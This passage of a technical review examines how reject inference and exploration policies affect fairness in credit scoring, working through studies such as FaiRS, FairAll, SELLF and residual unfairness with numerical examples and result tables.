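FaiRS can also handle measures that depend on the outcome. The average score among a group's would-be defaulters, for instance, becomes

[average of f(x) · μ(x) over the group] / [average of μ(x) over the group]

where μ(x) is the predicted default risk. An applicant with a 30% predicted risk counts three times as much as one with a 10% risk, so any error in μ(x) affects the fairness measure as well as the loss.

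### Commonwealth Bank's applicants

Coston and colleagues tested FaiRS on 7,414 personal loan applications made by new customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Some unfunded applicants had turned down the bank's offer, so not all of them were rejected.

Coston and colleagues compared groups by region, not by sex or ethnicity. They classed a region as disadvantaged if it was in the worst quarter on an official index built from census data such as household income and internet access. These regions supplied 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans, so about 41% of their applicants got a loan, compared with 46% elsewhere.

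Because the outcomes of unfunded applicants were unknown, the researchers simulated outcomes for everyone. They fitted one random forest to predict funding and another, trained on funded loans, to predict default. They then drew a funding decision and an outcome for each applicant from the predicted probabilities, and hid the outcomes of applicants who were not funded in the simulation. The comparison also included Target-Fair Covariate Shift, which reweights funded applicants and penalises unfairness.

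| Treatment of missing outcomes | Training outcome, funded | Training outcome, unfunded | Result among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Recorded | Left out | Lower AUC than with either way of filling in; FaiRS appeared to widen the gap |
| Filled in for the unfunded | Recorded | Predicted | FaiRS narrowed the gap with similar AUC |
| Filled in for everyone | Predicted | Predicted | FaiRS narrowed the gap with similar AUC |
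| Reweighted | Recorded, weighted | Left out | Similar AUC, but a wider gap than FaiRS with filled-in outcomes |

Among the methods that ignored unfunded applicants, only Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training, had a smaller gap than FaiRS with filled-in outcomes, but Fairlearn was less accurate. The differences were modest. Coston and colleagues plot gaps of roughly 0 to 4 percentage points and AUCs between about 0.66 and 0.70. The test set had 2,508 applicants, of whom only about 540 would have come from disadvantaged regions.

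Filling in outcomes also lowered the predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions, even before FaiRS reduced the gap. So reject inference does not necessarily disadvantage a group with few funded loans. Testing only on funded applicants would have understated every method's gap among all applicants.

When FaiRS used only funded applicants, it appeared to widen the gap it was meant to narrow. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the difference between training and test data, and note that the gap narrowed among funded applicants in the training data. Selection could also be part of the reason, as Favier and colleagues' analysis of demographic parity on selected data would suggest.

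Two features of the experiment favour filling in missing outcomes. First, the simulated decisions and outcomes depend only on recorded features, so outcomes are missing at random (MAR) by construction. Second, the forest that filled in the missing outcomes had the same type and settings as the forest that generated them. The generating forest extrapolated the "true" default risk of unfunded applicants from real funded loans. In training, it was 100 times as likely to sample a given defaulter as a given repayer, so simulated defaults were probably far more common than the bank's 2% unless the researchers rescaled its predictions. The results therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence on how the bank's real rejected applicants would have repaid.

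A second test, on the COMPAS records, shows how much equally accurate models can differ. Among models within 1% of the COMPAS score's training loss, the gap in average predicted risk between black and white defendants ranged from −6 to 12 percentage points. The COMPAS score had a gap of 19 points. This test used no reject inference, and the data exclude defendants who stayed in jail.

### Groups overrepresented among rejected applicants

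Past discrimination may have led lenders to reject far more members of one group than their risk justified. In *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?*, a talk at an Edinburgh credit-scoring conference, Casas, Yu and Mues (2025) ask whether reject inference then amplifies the bias. They planned to compare extrapolation, hard cutoffs, fuzzy augmentation and parcelling on Lending Club data, with ignoring the rejected applicants as a benchmark, and to propose fairer versions of these methods. The University of Edinburgh Business School's *past papers* archive has only an abstract, and no results appear to have been published. In a related talk, *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring*, Thompson, Yu and Mues (2025) raise the same concern about methods that assume rejected applicants are riskier. That project was also still in progress.

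Some effects on fairness follow from how the methods work. Fuzzy augmentation doesn't change a logistic regression with the same features, so it doesn't change the gap between groups either. Parcelling can change the gap a lot. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender accepts 80 from group A and 20 from group B. In both groups, 10% of accepted applicants default and 20% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Features such as postcode let the model tell the groups apart.

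| Estimated default rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Parcelling, twice the accepted rate | 12% | 18% | 6 points |
| Parcelling, three times the accepted rate | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| *Truth* | *12%* | *18%* | *6 points* |

The error in each group's estimated default rate is the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the error in the default rate assumed for them. A lender that assumes too high a rate therefore penalises group B four times as heavily as group A. Ignoring the rejected applicants makes group B look safer than it is in this example. But if discrimination meant that group B's rejected applicants would have defaulted at only 10%, ignoring them would give the correct estimate for group B, and doubling the rate would overestimate its defaults.

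Casas and colleagues call what they measure "(inferred) fairness". The Lending Club records lack outcomes for rejected applicants, and they seem to lack a protected attribute too, since the planned follow-up would use a lender's data with "a true sensitive attribute". In the lender's data, rejected applicants' outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR), which would make the test more realistic. But even with group membership recorded, the test would not show which method was closest to the truth unless those outcomes became known some other way.

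### Searching for wrongly rejected women

Women's World Banking, a non-profit organisation, promotes reject inference as a way to find creditworthy women whom lenders have turned away. In *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, written for the organisation, Mirpourian (2024) uses the method to identify mistakes after a lender has made its decision, so the lender can keep its existing scorecard. The organisation had worked with more than ten lenders and found most of them reluctant to change how they assess credit.

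The first of two methods is propensity score matching, which Mirpourian sets out in 14 steps. In outline:

1. Set aside 20% of approved applicants for testing.
2. Estimate every applicant's chance of approval, known as the propensity score.
3. Match each rejected applicant with up to 15 approved applicants whose scores are within a set distance, and drop anyone without a match.
4. Predict that the rejected applicant would have repaid if most of the matches did.
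5. Repeat with other algorithms and numbers of matches, and keep the combination with the fewest errors on the test set.

The majority vote amounts to a hard cutoff at 50%, so when most borrowers repay, it labels nearly every rejected applicant creditworthy. Mirpourian also reports the share of matches who repaid, such as two out of three, which a lender could compare with its own cutoff instead.

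Matching on the chance of approval can also make women seem less likely to repay than they are. Suppose a biased lender gives women with strong files and men with weak files the same 50% chance of approval, and 90% of these women and 60% of these men would repay. If the two groups are the same size, on average half of a rejected woman's matches will be men, and about 75% of all her matches will have repaid. The method would therefore underestimate her chance of repaying and overestimate a rejected man's. Matching women only with women would avoid this, if enough women had been approved.

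Matching, like reweighting, requires MAR and enough overlap between approved and rejected applicants, and Mirpourian states both conditions. The test uses only approved applicants, on the assumption that some rejected applicants do not differ systematically from them. That is plausible if loan officers rejected qualified women out of prejudice at the last stage of an otherwise sound process. But the lender would then be assuming that these rejections were mistaken, when it wanted to find out whether they were.

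The second method, Noisy Label Detection and Counterfactual Correction (NDCC), treats a wrong rejection as an incorrect label. Reviewers first check about 10% of the applications and correct any mistaken decisions. The method trains a model on these clean cases, flips some of their labels, and measures how the fit changes. It uses this change to set a threshold for how poorly a decision must fit the model before it counts as suspect. It then gives each suspect case the label that fits best, retrains, and repeats.

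NDCC depends heavily on the reviewers, who have to decide, without seeing an outcome, which rejected applicants would have repaid. It also looks for decisions that are out of line with the rest, so if a lender consistently turned down women with a certain kind of file, those rejections might not look suspect. Mirpourian suggests changing a rejected applicant's gender in the model to see whether the decision changes. This test can show that the model uses gender, but not whether the applicant would have repaid, and it misses features that stand in for gender.

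The guide contains no data set or results, so it has no estimate of the number of women whom lenders wrongly reject. A lender could reliably estimate that number with either method only if it later observed how some of the people identified as creditworthy repaid their loans.

### What funded loans can show

An auditor can learn something about bias by comparing borrowers who got loans, without guessing any outcomes. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 three-year loans that a large American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, and the researchers had all the features its risk model used, but not the risk scores.

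Coots and colleagues compared the lender's annual return on its loans across groups, rather than simply comparing default rates. If interest rates accurately reflect risk, the return should be about the same for every group. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group relative to its risk. Default rates are harder to interpret because they can differ between groups even when the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a default risk below 10%. If accepted applicants average 8% in one group and 3% in another, their default rates will differ, although both groups faced the same rule.

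| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

By this measure, pricing favoured Black borrowers and men. The lender's caution about risk would have had the opposite effect, because it sought higher returns from riskier borrowers, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. Differences in how people shop for loans did not seem to explain the gaps either.

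Errors in predicted risk were a better explanation. Coots and colleagues rebuilt the risk model from the same features, without race or gender. It underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The loans showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

These results concern prices, not approval decisions, as Coots and colleagues make clear. If a lender refused a random half of qualified minority applicants but priced loans fairly for the rest, the returns would still look equal. Only as an illustration, the researchers estimate that a model using race and gender, which American lending law forbids, would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women. The risk model was trained on funded loans, so these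 estimates assume that its predictions also hold for applicants the platform turned down.

The audit also gives reason to doubt that reject inference mainly amplifies bias against minorities. If the platform filled in missing outcomes with its own race- and gender-blind predictions, and the same errors extended to rejected applicants, the imputed outcomes would make rejected Black applicants look safer than they are and rejected women look riskier. Automated approval does not guarantee that outcomes are MAR. Coots and colleagues note that lower-risk applicants often decline an offer or find better terms elsewhere, so funded borrowers may be riskier than other approved applicants with the same features.

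### Scoring fairness on inferred outcomes

A fairness check on a lender's new model is circular if it relies on outcomes the lender has filled in and those outcomes contain the same errors as the model's predictions.

Suppose a lender rejected 100 women and 100 men with identical files, of whom 10 women and 30 men would have defaulted. A model that ignores gender predicts a 20% risk for all of them, and the lender fills in the outcomes accordingly:

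| Default rate among the rejected | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in outcomes | 20% | 20% |
| Predictions of the gender-blind model | 20% | 20% |
| Predictions of a correct model | 10% | 30% |
| *Truth* | *10%* | *30%* |

If the lender tests both models against the filled-in outcomes, the gender-blind model will look perfectly accurate for both groups, and the correct model will appear to underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's. The lender would then choose the worse model, and a larger sample would make the lender more confident in that choice.

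Equal opportunity checks can fail in a similar way. A lender might label rejected applicants "good" when their predicted risk is below 20%. If its new model gives similar predictions and accepts everyone below 20%, it will accept nearly all of these "good" applicants in every group. The difference between groups in their acceptance rates will be close to zero, whatever their true outcomes. The check is less circular if the lender fills in outcomes using a different model or credit bureau data, provided the errors in those outcomes differ from the new model's.

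Group membership is often inferred too. American lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about race, so the platform estimated it from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Mistakes in these estimates tend to shrink measured gaps. If 70% of the people classed as group B and 5% of those classed as group A really belong to group B, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as 6.5 points. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to repayment, which may be false when they depend on where people live. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that inferred race can substantially understate racial disparities, so their audit may understate the gaps.

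Few data sets record both group membership and outcomes for people the lender would normally reject. Monedo's randomly approved loans have the outcomes, but Kozodoi and colleagues used them to study accuracy across all applicants. Even with group membership recorded, the 1,967 loans would give only a rough estimate of fairness. If a fifth of the borrowers belonged to a minority, only about 134 minority borrowers would be good risks. With half of all good risks accepted, the margin of error on the equal-opportunity gap would be about 10 percentage points.

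## Learning over repeated decisions and accepting some cases to learn

A lender can lend to some applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. Some will default, which costs money, but the lender gets real outcomes instead of guesses. This matters most for a lender that retrains its model regularly, because each model's rejections determine which outcomes the next model can learn from.

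### Why a fixed cutoff may never correct a mistake

Retraining on granted loans corrects overestimates of a group's repayment rate more readily than underestimates. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. If its model predicts that 70% of a group would repay when 85% actually would, the lender rejects the whole group, and the next training set contains no repayments that would reveal the error. If the model predicts 85% and the true rate is 70%, the lender grants the loans, sees more defaults than predicted and tends to lower its estimate.

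Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* using FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. They simulated a new bank that breaks even at 70% repayment and whose applicants are 80% white and 20% black. The bank first lends to everyone above some starting score, then fits a logistic regression to the repayments and uses it to set a new cutoff. With a starting score of 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, even with 10,000 sampled applicants. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The useless rules still satisfied demographic parity, probably because they treated almost everyone alike.

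A correctly specified logistic regression would have extrapolated below the starting score, so the model here must have had the wrong form.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a lender whose first rule is too strict will never reach the best rule if each update accepts only people the previous rule would have accepted. Some learning algorithms produce such updates once they fit their training data without error. Loan data are usually too noisy for a perfect fit, and a model that extrapolates may lower its cutoff by itself. So the proof shows that a lender can remain too strict, but not that every lender with a fixed cutoff will.

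### Exploration and inverse propensity weighting

Exploration means deliberately accepting some applicants whom the model would reject. It need not be random; for example, a lender could accept every twentieth applicant below the cutoff. Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy exploring if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference* (Ding and Sykes, 2026) uses "exploration" differently, to mean choosing which rejected applicants to pseudo-label, which does not reveal their outcomes.

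The accepted applicants are still unrepresentative, but the lender now knows each one's chance of acceptance and can correct for it. Inverse propensity weighting divides each accepted case by that chance. To estimate how profitable a new rule would be, the lender calculates

(1/n) · [sum over accepted applicants of g(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − c) / e(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of applicants, e(x) is the chance of acceptance under the old rule, g(x) is the chance under the new one, and c is the break-even repayment rate. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c.

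Suppose 1,000 applicants score above the cutoff and 1,000 below it. The lender accepts everyone above the cutoff, and 100 of them default. It also accepts 50 applicants chosen at random from those below, and 15 of them default. The default rate among all accepted applicants is 115 out of 1,050, or 11%. Each of the 50 had a 5% chance of acceptance, so each is weighted as 20 applicants. The weighted total is 100 + 15 × 20 = 400 defaults among 2,000 applicants, or 20%.

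This is the same calculation as the reweighting used in credit scoring, but the lender sets the acceptance probabilities itself and none of them is zero. Unrecorded reasons for rejection also no longer bias the result, as long as staff do not override the random choice and the chosen applicants take the loans.

The main weakness is variance. With fewer loans below the cutoff, each one has a larger weight, and a single default can change the estimate considerably:

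| Accepted, of 1,000 below the cutoff | Weight of each | Change in estimated default rate below the cutoff from one extra default | Margin of error at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.5 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 points | 29 points |

Kilbertus and colleagues train the decision rule directly to maximise weighted profit minus a penalty for unequal acceptance rates. Their "logistic" policy gives everyone a chance of acceptance that rises with their score. Their "semi-logistic" policy accepts everyone with a good score and randomises decisions only for the rest.

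In simulations, fixed cutoffs got stuck at poor values, while both exploring policies found better ones. Exploration did not always make decisions more equal, since in one of the two simulated populations the more profitable rule had a larger gap between groups. On the COMPAS records of defendants, the fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies had accumulated more utility after about 100 of the 200 rounds and had smaller gaps in acceptance rates. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the COMPAS data probably have selective labels too.

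### FairAll: exploration with unlabelled data

Kilbertus and colleagues train only on accepted cases. Rateike and colleagues argue that this makes the decision rule unstable, so the same person could get different decisions depending on when they apply or on the random numbers used to start training. Their method, FairAll, also uses the features of rejected applicants.

FairAll assumes a true target T, such as a student's potential, that has the same distribution in every group. The features X and the recorded outcome Y, such as grades, depend on T, on the group S and on noise. A variational autoencoder, similar to Mancisidor and colleagues' deep generative models, summarises each applicant as a hidden representation z, which is the only input to the decision rule. The network that reconstructs the features from z also receives S, so z does not need to contain information about the group.

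Rateike and colleagues show that the information in z equals the information in T plus the noise, minus the model's approximation error. This only loosely supports using z in place of T, because we cannot tell from the total how much of z is target and how much is noise.

To include rejected applicants, FairAll models the lender's utility, A · (Y − c), instead of the outcome. The utility of an accepted applicant is 1 − c or −c, and that of a rejected one is always zero. The autoencoder's objective for an accepted applicant with utility u is

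average over z of [log p(x | z, s) + log p(u | z, s)] − KL

KL is a penalty for values of z that stray from a fixed distribution. For a rejected applicant, a utility of zero is certain, and log 1 = 0, so the second term disappears:

average over u and z of [log p(x | z, s)] − KL

Every applicant can therefore enter this part of the training without inverse propensity weights. But the zero records only that the lender made no loan, not whether the applicant would have repaid. Computing z for a rejected applicant still requires the outcome a loan would have had (the u in the average). FairAll predicts this outcome with a separate classifier, trained only on accepted applicants with inverse propensity weights. It then trains the decision rule on all applicants, using utilities predicted by the autoencoder, a form of pseudo-label.

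Training has two phases:

1. In Phase I, the autoencoder learns from a large set of people with features but no outcomes. A university might use the records of all school leavers, including those who never applied.
2. In Phase II, applicants arrive in batches. The current rule decides by chance, with probabilities that depend on z, and the accepted applicants' outcomes become known. FairAll then updates the autoencoder and the rule before the next batch.

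### What FairAll achieved

Rateike and colleagues tested FairAll on simulated law-school applicants and three real data sets: COMPAS (5,278 defendants), CREDIT (1,000 people in a German credit file) and MEPS (17,570 people in an American health survey). The protected attribute was gender in CREDIT and race in the other two. They ran each test from 10 random initialisations, with 64 applicants at each of 200 time steps. In the main tests on real data, the starting rule accepted 10% to 18% of people and favoured one group. On COMPAS, it accepted 15% of one racial group and 7% of the other.

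The table shows utility per 100 applicants, followed by the gap in acceptance rates in percentage points, both averaged over the 200 steps. Higher utility and smaller gaps are better.

| Method | COMPAS | CREDIT | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll, both phases | 6.2 / 10.4 | 20.3 / 8.2 | 8.0 / 10.1 |
| FairAll, Phase II only | 5.1 / 10.6 | 19.8 / 7.8 | 7.7 / 9.4 |
| Autoencoder, labelled cases only in Phase II | 2.3 / 10.7 | 16.3 / 10.0 | 5.6 / 10.3 |
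| Kilbertus-style policy, fairness penalty | 3.6 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 11.0 |
| Kilbertus-style policy, no penalty | 4.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 19.1 |

FairAll had higher utility than the Kilbertus-style policy with a fairness penalty on all three data sets, but it was only slightly fairer. On COMPAS its gap was 10.4 points, compared with 10.8 for the Kilbertus-style policy, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9 across runs. In Rateike and colleagues' own results, skipping Phase I gave smaller gaps than the full method on CREDIT and MEPS, which contradicts their claim that the full method consistently accumulated more utility and less unfairness than the others.

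The acceptance gap was also more stable under FairAll than under the penalised policy. Between steps 125 and 200, it typically varied by 1.0 point versus 1.8 on COMPAS, 3.0 versus 3.6 on CREDIT, and 1.8 versus 2.6 on MEPS. The autoencoder that used only labelled cases in Phase II had even steadier gaps, at 0.7, 1.7 and 0.7 points on the same three datasets in that order, but much lower utility.

The CREDIT results are the least reliable. A run makes 12,800 decisions on data from 1,000 people, so the same people must reappear many times. An applicant rejected by chance in one round could be accepted in another, which makes learning easier than it would be for a real lender.

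These experiments do not show that unlabelled data are enough without exploration. Every method in the table decides partly by chance and keeps collecting new outcomes, and FairAll's classifier still needs the inverse propensity weights. The comparison with the labelled-only autoencoder doesn't isolate the value of unlabelled data, because that version also applies the weights to its whole objective, which adds variance.

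### Whether the true target is equal across groups

FairAll's fairness depends on T having the same distribution in every group. For credit, Rateike and colleagues suggest that T could be willingness to repay. But they point out that a bank's profit depends on ability to repay, which may differ between men and women because of the gender pay gap.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender that accepts 70 from each group must refuse at least 10 people in the first who would have repaid, and lend to at least 10 in the second who will default. If the difference in repayment rates comes from unequal pay, one may consider it unjust, but those 10 or more loans would still default.

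The experiments cannot test the assumption that potential is independent of the sensitive attribute. In the law-school simulation, where potential is independent of gender by design, FairAll came close to the best fair rule. When Rateike and colleagues measured utility by true potential, it did about as well as the policy without a fairness penalty. The real data sets contain only recorded outcomes, so nobody can tell whether FairAll's decisions followed true potential or ignored real differences in risk. A lender would need separate evidence, for example on whether recorded defaults misstate one group's ability to repay.

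### How many rejected applicants to accept

A lender may be able to discover that its retraining has gone wrong by accepting only a few applicants it would otherwise reject. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several reject inference methods in a retraining cycle, with two types of model and three real credit data sets. Accuracy rose while recall collapsed. A lender going by accuracy would accept none of the rejected applicants, but accepting some improved its ability to screen out defaulters. Accepting 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the problem was, "at near-zero cost".

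That cost depends on how many people a lender rejects. Lending Club declined about 1.6 million applications in 2014. Accepting 2% of them would have added about 32,000 loans, an increase of about 14%, and accepting 5% would have added more than a third. One of the three data sets also comes from Lending Club, whose records contain outcomes only for funded loans. The "rejected" applicants in that test were therefore presumably people Lending Club had accepted, and applicants it actually rejected would probably default more often.

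Detecting a problem across all rejected applicants is also easier than measuring it for a small group. If a lender accepts 2% of 10,000 applicants it would otherwise reject, it gets 200 outcomes, enough to estimate a 30% default rate to within about 6 points. A group that makes up 5% of those applicants would supply only 10 of the outcomes, giving a margin of error of 29 points.

One response is to explore more where predictions are less certain. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that accepts an applicant if the predicted chance of repayment plus its margin of error exceeds the cutoff. If the cutoff is 80% and two applicants each have a predicted chance of 75%, the lender would reject the one with a margin of 4 points and accept the one with a margin of 18. Groups with few past loans would benefit most, although the rule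 doesn't explicitly favour them.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, however, targeting made little difference. The simulated lender updated a logistic regression over ten quarters. Three versions of it accepted extra applicants, chosen at random, by predicted repayment or by uncertainty, and all three performed much like a lender that accepted no extra applicants. One likely reason is that the lender started with a full set of outcomes from the first quarter, so it had little selection bias to correct. Also, some of the simulated bias was in the recorded outcomes, and collecting more outcomes doesn't correct wrong labels.

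A fourth method, which does not explore, narrowed the gaps considerably with little loss of profit. It uses the model's own predictions to estimate a value for each rejection and adds this to the profit on granted loans, so it resembles reject inference. Lee and colleagues define rejecting a future defaulter as a gain, but their training formula gives each rejection a value equal to the profit expected from the loan. If the predictions are right, accepting and rejecting an applicant then have the same value, so it is unclear why the method worked.

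### When decisions change the applicants

Kilbertus et al. and Rateike et al. assume that the applicant population stays the same, but a repaid loan can improve someone's credit record and a default can damage it. Valdrighi et al. study fairness when decisions have such effects. Their algorithm, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes and limits both the measured fairness gap and the distortion that prediction errors could add. If the total tolerance is 5 percentage points, each is limited to 2.5.

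SELLF estimates the errors for rejected applicants by weighting accepted ones, and reduces the variance in two ways. First, it counts acceptances under all earlier rules. An applicant with a 5% chance of acceptance in each of ten rounds has a 40% chance of being accepted at least once, so the weights are much smaller. Second, it penalises rules that would need large weights, which leads the lender to accept more of the people it usually rejects.

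In a simulated loan market, borrowers have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. The lender starts with 1,000 units of money and breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%.

| Lender's method | Average equal-opportunity gap | Average money |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Fairness method using accepted outcomes only | 37 points | 1,627 |
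| Same fairness method, given all outcomes | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, rejecting anyone with under a 25% chance of acceptance | 5 points | 1,326 |

The fairness method that used only accepted outcomes was barely fairer than maximising profit, because the gap it measured was always zero. SELLF nearly closed the true gap, but the lender's average gain fell about 60%, from 625 to 246. In a school-admissions simulation, where fairness meant equal exam pass rates across groups, no method brought the gap below 5 points. SELLF's gap averaged 12 points, the same as that of the method with all outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning by deploying a rule may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences, and leave a version that learns from historical records to future work.

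### Who bears the cost of exploration

In the example with 2,000 applicants, suppose each repaid loan earns the lender 0.2 units and each default loses 0.8, so the lender breaks even at 80% repayment. The 1,000 ordinary loans earn 900 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8 = 100 units. The 50 exploratory loans return 35 × 0.2 − 15 × 0.8 = −5 units, so exploration costs the lender 5% of its profit from ordinary loans.

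Of the borrowers, 35 get a loan they would otherwise have been refused, and repay it. Another 15 default, and may end up with debts, collection fees and a worse credit record. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind on their repayments. The lender keeps the information from these loans, and future applicants may benefit from a better model, but the people who defaulted may find it harder to borrow again.

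When a lender targets exploration at a group with few past loans, members of that group get more credit and, if their true repayment rate is low, more defaults. Rateike and colleagues cite a warning that lending to people who cannot repay can make inequality worse. A lender could reduce the harm by making exploratory loans smaller or by not reporting their defaults to credit bureaus. However, repayment of a small loan is weaker evidence that the borrower would repay a large one.

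Random decisions can also treat two people with identical files differently, which Lee and colleagues warn could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. They add that customers may not accept random decisions as fair, especially if the procedure is unfamiliar. The semi-logistic policy avoids refusing good applicants by chance, but it still chooses at random among those below the cutoff.

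Outside lending, accepting cases in order to learn from them can harm third parties. If a court released defendants at random to learn who would reoffend, any new crimes would harm other people. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip and call for a wider discussion of the ethics of random decisions in criminal justice. A payment company that lets suspicious transactions through to learn which are fraudulent can at least refund the victims.

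## Training-time correction compared with safeguards applied after training

Exploration improves the data a lender trains on. A lender can also leave training unchanged and correct the finished model by adjusting thresholds, auditing decisions or having staff review them. These safeguards don't require guessing anyone's outcome during training, but missing outcomes are usually still a problem because the lender needs outcomes to set up or test the safeguards.

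### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues leave the score unchanged and give each group its own threshold. To reach equal opportunity, a lender would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Collect the scores, groups and outcomes of a sample of people.
2. In each group, take the people who repaid and rank them by score.
3. Pick an acceptance rate, such as 80%, and set each group's threshold at the score that 80% of its repayers exceed.
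4. Calculate the profit, then try other rates and keep the most profitable one.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because it also requires equal acceptance rates among defaulters, and one threshold per group can rarely equalise both rates. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two thresholds in a group where necessary and decide at random for people who score between them.

These rules were tested on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default.

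| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. However, the data suited the method unusually well, because "default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. A person refused by one lender could therefore still have an outcome from another. A lender with only its own loan records would not have outcomes for the people it refused.

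Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score equals the true probability of repayment given a person's features and group, no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity with a lower expected loss than the best thresholds on that score. If the score is nearly right, the thresholds are nearly optimal. This suggests using training to make the score accurate and thresholds to make the decisions fair. Reject inference could still help with the training.

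### Changing decisions near the cutoff

Kamiran and colleagues proposed a related method, reject option classification, in 2012. The name does not refer to rejected applicants. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) describes the method as changing only the model's low-confidence decisions. Near the cutoff, it turns some acceptances in the favoured group into refusals and some refusals in the disadvantaged group into acceptances.

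Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender accepts anyone with at least an 80% predicted chance of repaying. The lender accepts 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. If 10 people in group A score between 80% and 85%, and 10 in group B score between 75% and 80%, reversing those 20 decisions brings both groups to 50. This has the same effect as setting a threshold of 85% for group A and 75% for group B, but the method requires both thresholds to move by the same amount.

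This version aims at demographic parity and needs no outcomes, whereas a version for equal opportunity does.

| Safeguard | Needed for each decision | Needed to set it up or test it |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds for demographic parity | Score and group | Scores and groups of all applicants |
| Group thresholds for equal opportunity | Score and group | The same, plus outcomes |
| Changes near the cutoff | Score and group | Outcomes, unless the aim is demographic parity |
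| Audit of acceptance rates | Nothing | Decisions and groups |
| Audit of errors | Nothing | Decisions, groups and outcomes |
| Human second review | The applicant's file, ideally with new information | Outcomes of refusals that reviewers reversed and of those they upheld |

### Equal on the records, unequal among applicants

In an invented example, a lender fills the "outcomes" entries with data from accepted applicants only. Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay. The lender's old policy accepted 80 of these applicants in group A and 40 in group B. In both groups, a new model approves 90% of those the old policy accepted and 50% of those it rejected.

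| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the old policy | 80 | 40 |
| – of whom the new model approves | 72 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Rejected by the old policy | 20 | 60 |
| – of whom the new model approves | 10 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| *All approved by the new model* | *82%* | *66%* |

On the lender's records, the new model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, with a true positive rate of 90% in each group. Among all good applicants, however, the groups' rates differ by 16 percentage points. A lender that had tuned its thresholds on these records would believe that the model needed no further correction.

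Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou call the remaining gap residual unfairness, in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. Let F be the share of a group's good applicants whom the new model refuses. Once the lender has equalised F on its records, the true gap in favour of group A is

(F on A's records − F among all of A) − (F on B's records − F among all of B)

In the example, this is (10 − 18) − (10 − 34) = 16 points. The gap depends on how much better each group's accepted members score than the rest of the group. If the old policy required higher scores from good applicants in group B, its records overstate group B's overall scores more than the other group's, and the lender sets group B's threshold too high. Kallus and Zhou prove that under such conditions the "corrected" decisions also harm the group that the old decisions harmed.

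One simulation used 100,000 loan applicants in two equal-sized groups. Past approvals depended only on recorded features, so the missing repayment outcomes were missing at random (MAR) and the lender could know each applicant's true chance of repaying. Even with a perfect score, thresholds based on accepted applicants were always harsher on the disadvantaged group than thresholds based on all applicants. Reject inference that only improved the score would therefore not have fixed the decisions, because the lender also needed the right sample for setting its thresholds.

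Under MAR, no gap remains if past acceptance depended only on group membership, for example if a lender accepted 80% of one group and 40% of the other at random. The gap also doesn't always hurt the group one would expect. Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes from old credit card data, and thresholds set on the rest disadvantaged people under about 32. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, the thresholds disadvantaged older people.

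Their largest test uses police records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated the rates for the city as a whole:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the whole city |
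|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

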